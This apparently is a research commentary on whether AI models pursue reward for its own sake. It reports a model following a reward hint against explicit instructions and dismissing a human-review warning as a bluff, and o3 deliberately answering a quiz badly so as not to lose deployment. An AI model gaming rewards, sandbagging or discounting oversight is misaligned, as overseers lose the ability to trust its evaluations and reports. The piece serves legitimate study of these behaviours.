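Anthropic added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests after earlier audits missed serious misbehaviour in its models. The task should show whether a model will cheat when it can't succeed honestly, but it won't show what motivates the model to succeed.

### Wanting a score for its own sake

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a very simple conflict between reward and instructions. o3 receives an instruction about what kind of number to give and a hint that an odd number will earn the reward. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the researchers emphatically said they didn't want this or warned that humans would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

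One reader argued that a model with a secret long-term plan would be unlikely to risk exposing itself for a high score, so this model probably just wanted the reward. One of the researchers replied that the model hadn't yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect open cheating to have bad consequences for it. A scheming model might also expect the company to release it anyway. The researcher thought nobody could yet tell whether this model wanted reward for its own sake, and that seems right. We can learn from cheating why a model wants a high score only if the score conflicts with something else the model might want.

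In one of OpenAI's tests, a model takes a quiz after being told that it won't be deployed if it scores above a certain level. o3 gave deliberately poor answers in 1.7 per cent of samples at the end of its capability training, and the released model did so in 10.8 per cent. If a model gives up marks to stay in use, it doesn't pursue marks above everything else. But o3 often suspected that a hidden grader was judging something other than its answers, so it might have done badly on the quiz to score well with that grader.

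Højmark and colleagues' method could make the comparison cleaner. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that a benchmark still produces a score, but that the company deletes it unread. A model that wanted high scores only to stay in use would have no reason to cheat on that benchmark. If a model kept cheating, but stopped after being trained on documents saying that the benchmark no longer produced a score, we would have good evidence that it wanted the score for its own sake.
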